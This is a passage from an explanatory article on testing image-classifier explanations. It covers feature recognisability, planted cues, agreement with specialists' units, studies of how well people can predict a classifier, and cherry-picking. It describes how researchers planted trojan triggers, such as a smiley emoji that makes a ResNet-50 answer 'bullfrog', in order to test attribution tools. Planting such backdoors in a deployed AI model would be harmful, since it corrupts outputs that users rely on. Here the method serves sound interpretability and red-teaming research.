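| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People did much better than chance at locating features from every network. The features of the two ordinary supervised classifiers, ViT-B and ViT-S, were generally easier to recognise than those of the four newer general-purpose networks. The best predictor of the location score was how concentrated a feature was within the picture (correlation 0.91), although both measures used heatmaps from RISE. When Colin and colleagues scored the clicks with another heatmap method, the networks stayed in broadly the same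 order.

They also conclude that a network's performance on visual tasks does not predict how recognisable its features are, but six networks are too few to establish this. The correlation between segmentation performance and the fit of the descriptions was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant in such a small sample.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what the features were. Someone who names discovered features by looking through examples may therefore be confident in a wrong name.

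## Checking whether the chosen units gave a useful explanation

If we treat a whole photograph as one unit, that unit is sufficient for the classifier's decision. It is also necessary and minimal, as long as the classifier assigns the blank image a different class. The explanation passes all three tests but doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered. To check whether the units were well chosen, we can plant a cue and see whether the explanation shows it, compare the units with those that specialists use, and test whether the explanation helps people understand the classifier. Planting a cue should come first, because a method that misses it is not worth testing on people.

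### Planting a known cue

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is right because we usually don't know what a classifier relies on. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley emoji onto about 1 in 3,000 ImageNet photographs, labelled those photographs "bullfrog", and briefly retrained a ResNet-50. Adding the emoji to a new photograph then produced "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. With all 12 trojans, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

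Researchers ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing pasted triggers and measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's location. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier. Only occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector, though LIME and four other methods did slightly better than it on average.

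Occlusion's success is some evidence for using patches instead of pixels, but the triggers were squares 64 pixels wide, which suits a method that hides patches. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion often works poorly for very small cues, very large ones and sets of cues.

The correlation is also low for small sufficient sets. The trigger covers about 8% of the image, so a map that marked a quarter of the trigger and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, even if that quarter was enough to produce "bullfrog". For a minimal set, it is fairer to measure the fraction of the set that lies inside the trigger.

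Some triggers have no specific location in the image. Another trojan made the network answer "ice cream" whenever Casper and colleagues redrew a photograph in the texture of elephant skin. Planting a style trigger like this would be a good way to test whether concept units can reveal triggers that region and object units can't.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, used a planted cue to compare three ways of scoring concepts. They added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures and trained a new classifier at each of 11 rates. As the block became more reliable, the classifiers relied less on real concepts such as "smiling", so the scores for those concepts should have fallen. The table shows the correlation between the concept scores and a measure of how much the classifier still relied on real concepts. A good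 method should have a correlation close to 1:

| Method | How it tests a concept | Objects and scenes | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | Hides the patches that best match the concept's name | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along a concept vector | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| PCBM, ResNet-18 version | Trains a second model to imitate the classifier using concepts | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| PCBM, CLIP version | Same | −0.62 | 0.71 |
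| PCBM, SigLIP version | Same | −0.63 | 0.66 |

Only Hide and Seek, the team's own method, had a strong positive correlation on both collections. However, the test favours methods that measure the size of an effect. If a classifier has learned little except the block, hiding a mouth will barely change its output. A standard TCAV score depends only on the direction of each effect, so it may not fall when every effect shrinks. The test also didn't require any method to identify the block. None of the 26 facial attributes resembles the block, so a user would see low scores for all of them and have to guess why.

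*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that the saliency map for a single picture may not show a shortcut even when the classifier uses it consistently. The paper therefore summarises the maps from many pictures by named segment, which revealed shortcuts that had little effect on accuracy.

Training a second classifier without the cue also helps. The explanation fails if it doesn't rank the cue higher for the classifier that uses it than for the one that doesn't. The units are at fault if the explanation reveals the cue when the image is divided one way but not another, as happened with the identification codes in scanned documents. Passing this test is only modest evidence, because networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and Casper and colleagues expect real faults to be harder to find.

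### Comparing the units with those of specialists

A surgeon talks about the liver and the gallbladder, not superpixel 37. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measured how closely different units match the structures that specialists use. One of their collections has 1,015 images from gallbladder operations, in which surgeons outlined the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, an area next to the bile ducts. The score works as follows:

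1. Compare each unit with every outlined structure. The overlap is the number of pixels they share divided by the number of pixels in either. Keep the highest overlap.
2. Give each pixel the average overlap of the units that contain it, or 0 if no unit does.
3. Average over all pixels.

These are the results for the surgical images and for chest X-rays:

| Units | Surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
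| Whole image as one unit | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Random groups of pixels | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| CRAFT | 0.028 | 0.118 |

Treating the whole image as one unit scored best on the surgical images because of how the score works. Suppose the liver is the largest structure and fills 40% of an image. The whole image then has an overlap of 0.40 with the liver, and every pixel gets 0.40. If we instead cut the liver into four equal pieces that together cover it exactly, each piece has an overlap of only 0.25, which is lower than the score without any division.

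A low score doesn't show that small units are useless, since an explanation can combine several of them. The fairest comparison is between divisions with about the same number of regions. Segment Anything scored best on the surgical images and Quickshift on the X-rays. The reference outlines for the X-rays came from a trained model instead of radiologists, so those scores partly measure agreement between two programs.

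Matching a specialist's units doesn't show that the classifier uses them. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a metal marker in the corner of the film. Units that trace the lungs and heart perfectly would score well for agreement with specialists, but none of them would isolate the marker. A low score can mean that the units are badly drawn, or that the classifier relies on something specialists ignore.

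*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to FIX, found a similar gap in written explanations. It scored language models' explanations in seven tasks against criteria approved by specialists, for example that being over 65 raises the risk from sepsis. Models that did well on a task didn't necessarily give reasons that matched the criteria. In one illustration, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, but one cites the patient's temperature and heart rate while the other cites an age of 37. An AI system drafted the criteria and the specialists left about 90% of them unchanged, so they may partly reflect the system's draft rather than the specialists' own judgement.

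### Testing whether people understand the classifier better

The easiest test is whether people recognise the units. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 people a highlighted region and asked which of five groups of examples it belonged to. People chose correctly 70% of the time when the regions came from Segment Anything, 43% with ACE's superpixels, and 31% with MCD, an older method that uses positions in the network's internal grid. They excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing, which raises all three figures a little.

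Asking people whether they recognise a concept can give a different result from testing whether they can match it correctly. People called 50% of MCD's concepts recognisable and 46% of ACE's, but they matched fewer of MCD's correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class looked very similar, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart.

A concept can also be clear even when its location is not. *LLEXICORP* (2025) tested a system that describes a network's concepts in words and highlights them in the image. Participants agreed only 61% of the time that the highlighted areas showed the concept. When they accepted both the concept and its location, they called the explanation useful 89% of the time.

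#### Predicting the classifier's answers

A stricter test is whether people can predict what the classifier will do. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, tested this with 465 people. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's answers, and four of the five groups also saw an explanation. All five groups then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs without an explanation.

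The team's own method, VisionLogic, uses neurons as units. It picks the smallest number of top-contributing neurons that reproduce the classifier's answer, then blurs areas of the picture until it finds one that switches a chosen neuron off. The user sees that area. These are the average accuracies over three sessions:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
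| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Saliency maps (control) | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

For huskies and wolves, people did significantly better with VisionLogic than in any other condition, including no explanation. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report that VisionLogic significantly outperformed ACE and CRAFT. For the foxes, people did best with no explanation. ACE and CRAFT were never more than half a point better than no explanation, so using concepts as units doesn't by itself help people predict a classifier's output.

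The saliency maps never helped either, but this is weak evidence against pixel maps. Geng and colleagues call them "bottom-up" maps, which usually means that they show what stands out in a picture, regardless of what the classifier does. They took the design from an earlier series of studies, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes. Those studies used deliberately uninformative explanations as controls, to check whether seeing any explanation made people pay more attention. People given these controls were worse at predicting the classifier than people given no explanation. Casper and colleagues cite better evidence against attribution maps, a 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues in which the maps were less useful than example pictures.

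An uninformative control is important because even uninformative explanations can help people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI system's help. Highlighting words with LIME improved their accuracy, but so did highlighting words at random. Without the random condition, the researchers might have credited LIME's choice of words for the whole improvement.

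The same reanalysis suggests that some null results occur because explanations add little to what people already know. This made a large improvement unlikely in a second experiment, on judging whether texts were positive or negative. It may also partly explain the fox result, since people were already right 86% of the time. But they started at 89% for otters and beavers and still improved with VisionLogic. Another possibility is that a highlighted ear doesn't help people predict the classifier's answer, because both foxes have ears.

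#### Finding a planted fault

Casper and colleagues also tested whether people could identify the triggers of their trojans. The nine tools they used generate or select images likely to produce the wrong answer, instead of marking parts of a given picture. The 1,000 participants, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the output of all nine, tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people using even the best single tools averaged under 50%. No tool reliably revealed the style triggers.

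### Choosing the units after seeing the results

Suppose an investigator explains one photograph of a wolf using every combination of four kinds of unit, three replacement values and three confidence thresholds, which gives 36 explanations. If each has a 5% chance of highlighting the wolf's face by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^36, or 84%. The real figure would be lower, because explanations of the same picture tend to be similar. But an investigator who expects to see the face and publishes only the explanation that shows it has learned very little about the classifier.

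Quality scores may not reveal this kind of selection. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that show how an input would have to change to get a different answer. The scores often varied more between random seeds than between selected and unselected explanations, and selection sometimes improved them. The paper therefore recommends checking whether an explanation follows a procedure stated in advance. Deletion scores don't avoid the problem, because the investigator also chooses the replacement value they depend on.

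Hide and Seek shows how much such choices can matter. On faces, when it used SigLIP to locate the concepts, its scores had a correlation of 0.615 with reference scores for a ResNet-18, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. With CLIP and the same preparation steps, the correlation was 0.237, below TCAV's. Using CLIP without those steps gave 0.409. Tokas and colleagues report all of these results, but they recommend SigLIP based on the same reference scores that they use to compare methods.

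The remedy is to fix the units, replacement value and threshold before explaining the pictures that matter. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before running an experiment. They can still run preliminary experiments, or preregister a rule for choosing the settings. For image explanations, researchers could try several kinds of unit on 30 practice photographs, choose one, and use it unchanged on new photographs.

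*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else discourages people from trying again until they like the result. The argument applies at least as well to image explanations, which often take only seconds to produce. Trying other units afterwards is still a useful check, provided the investigator labels it as exploration and reports every attempt.

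### What a report of a minimal explanation should state

The example below is an invented report on a wildlife photograph. With only 18 regions, the investigator can test every mask, so the sets are exactly minimal.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and decision | ResNet-50, "fox", confidence 0.88 |
| Units | 18 SLIC regions, compactness 10 |
| Replacement value | Average colour of the training photographs |
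| Passing a test | Sufficient: "fox" stays the winning class with a confidence of at least 0.79 (90% of the original). Necessary: another class wins. |
| Search | All 2^18 = 262,144 masks |
| Smallest sufficient set | Head, chest and one patch of snow; 14% of the image; confidence 0.81 |
| Other minimal sufficient sets | Four |
| Smallest necessary set | Six regions, 37% of the image; hiding them gives "dog" 0.41 and "fox" 0.22 |
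| Result with another replacement value | With blur, the sufficient set still passes (0.84), but the necessary set fails because "fox" still wins with 0.52 |
| Planted cue | A red tag ranked first in 46 of 50 photographs for a classifier trained to use it, and in 2 of 50 for one that was not |
| Match with specialists' units | Not tested |
| Test with people | 40 people with the explanation predicted 74% of the classifier's answers and 40 without it predicted 71%; 95% interval for the difference, −2 to 8 points, so no clear benefit |
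| Choices made in advance | Units, replacement value and threshold, chosen from three combinations on 30 other photographs; blur added afterwards as a check |
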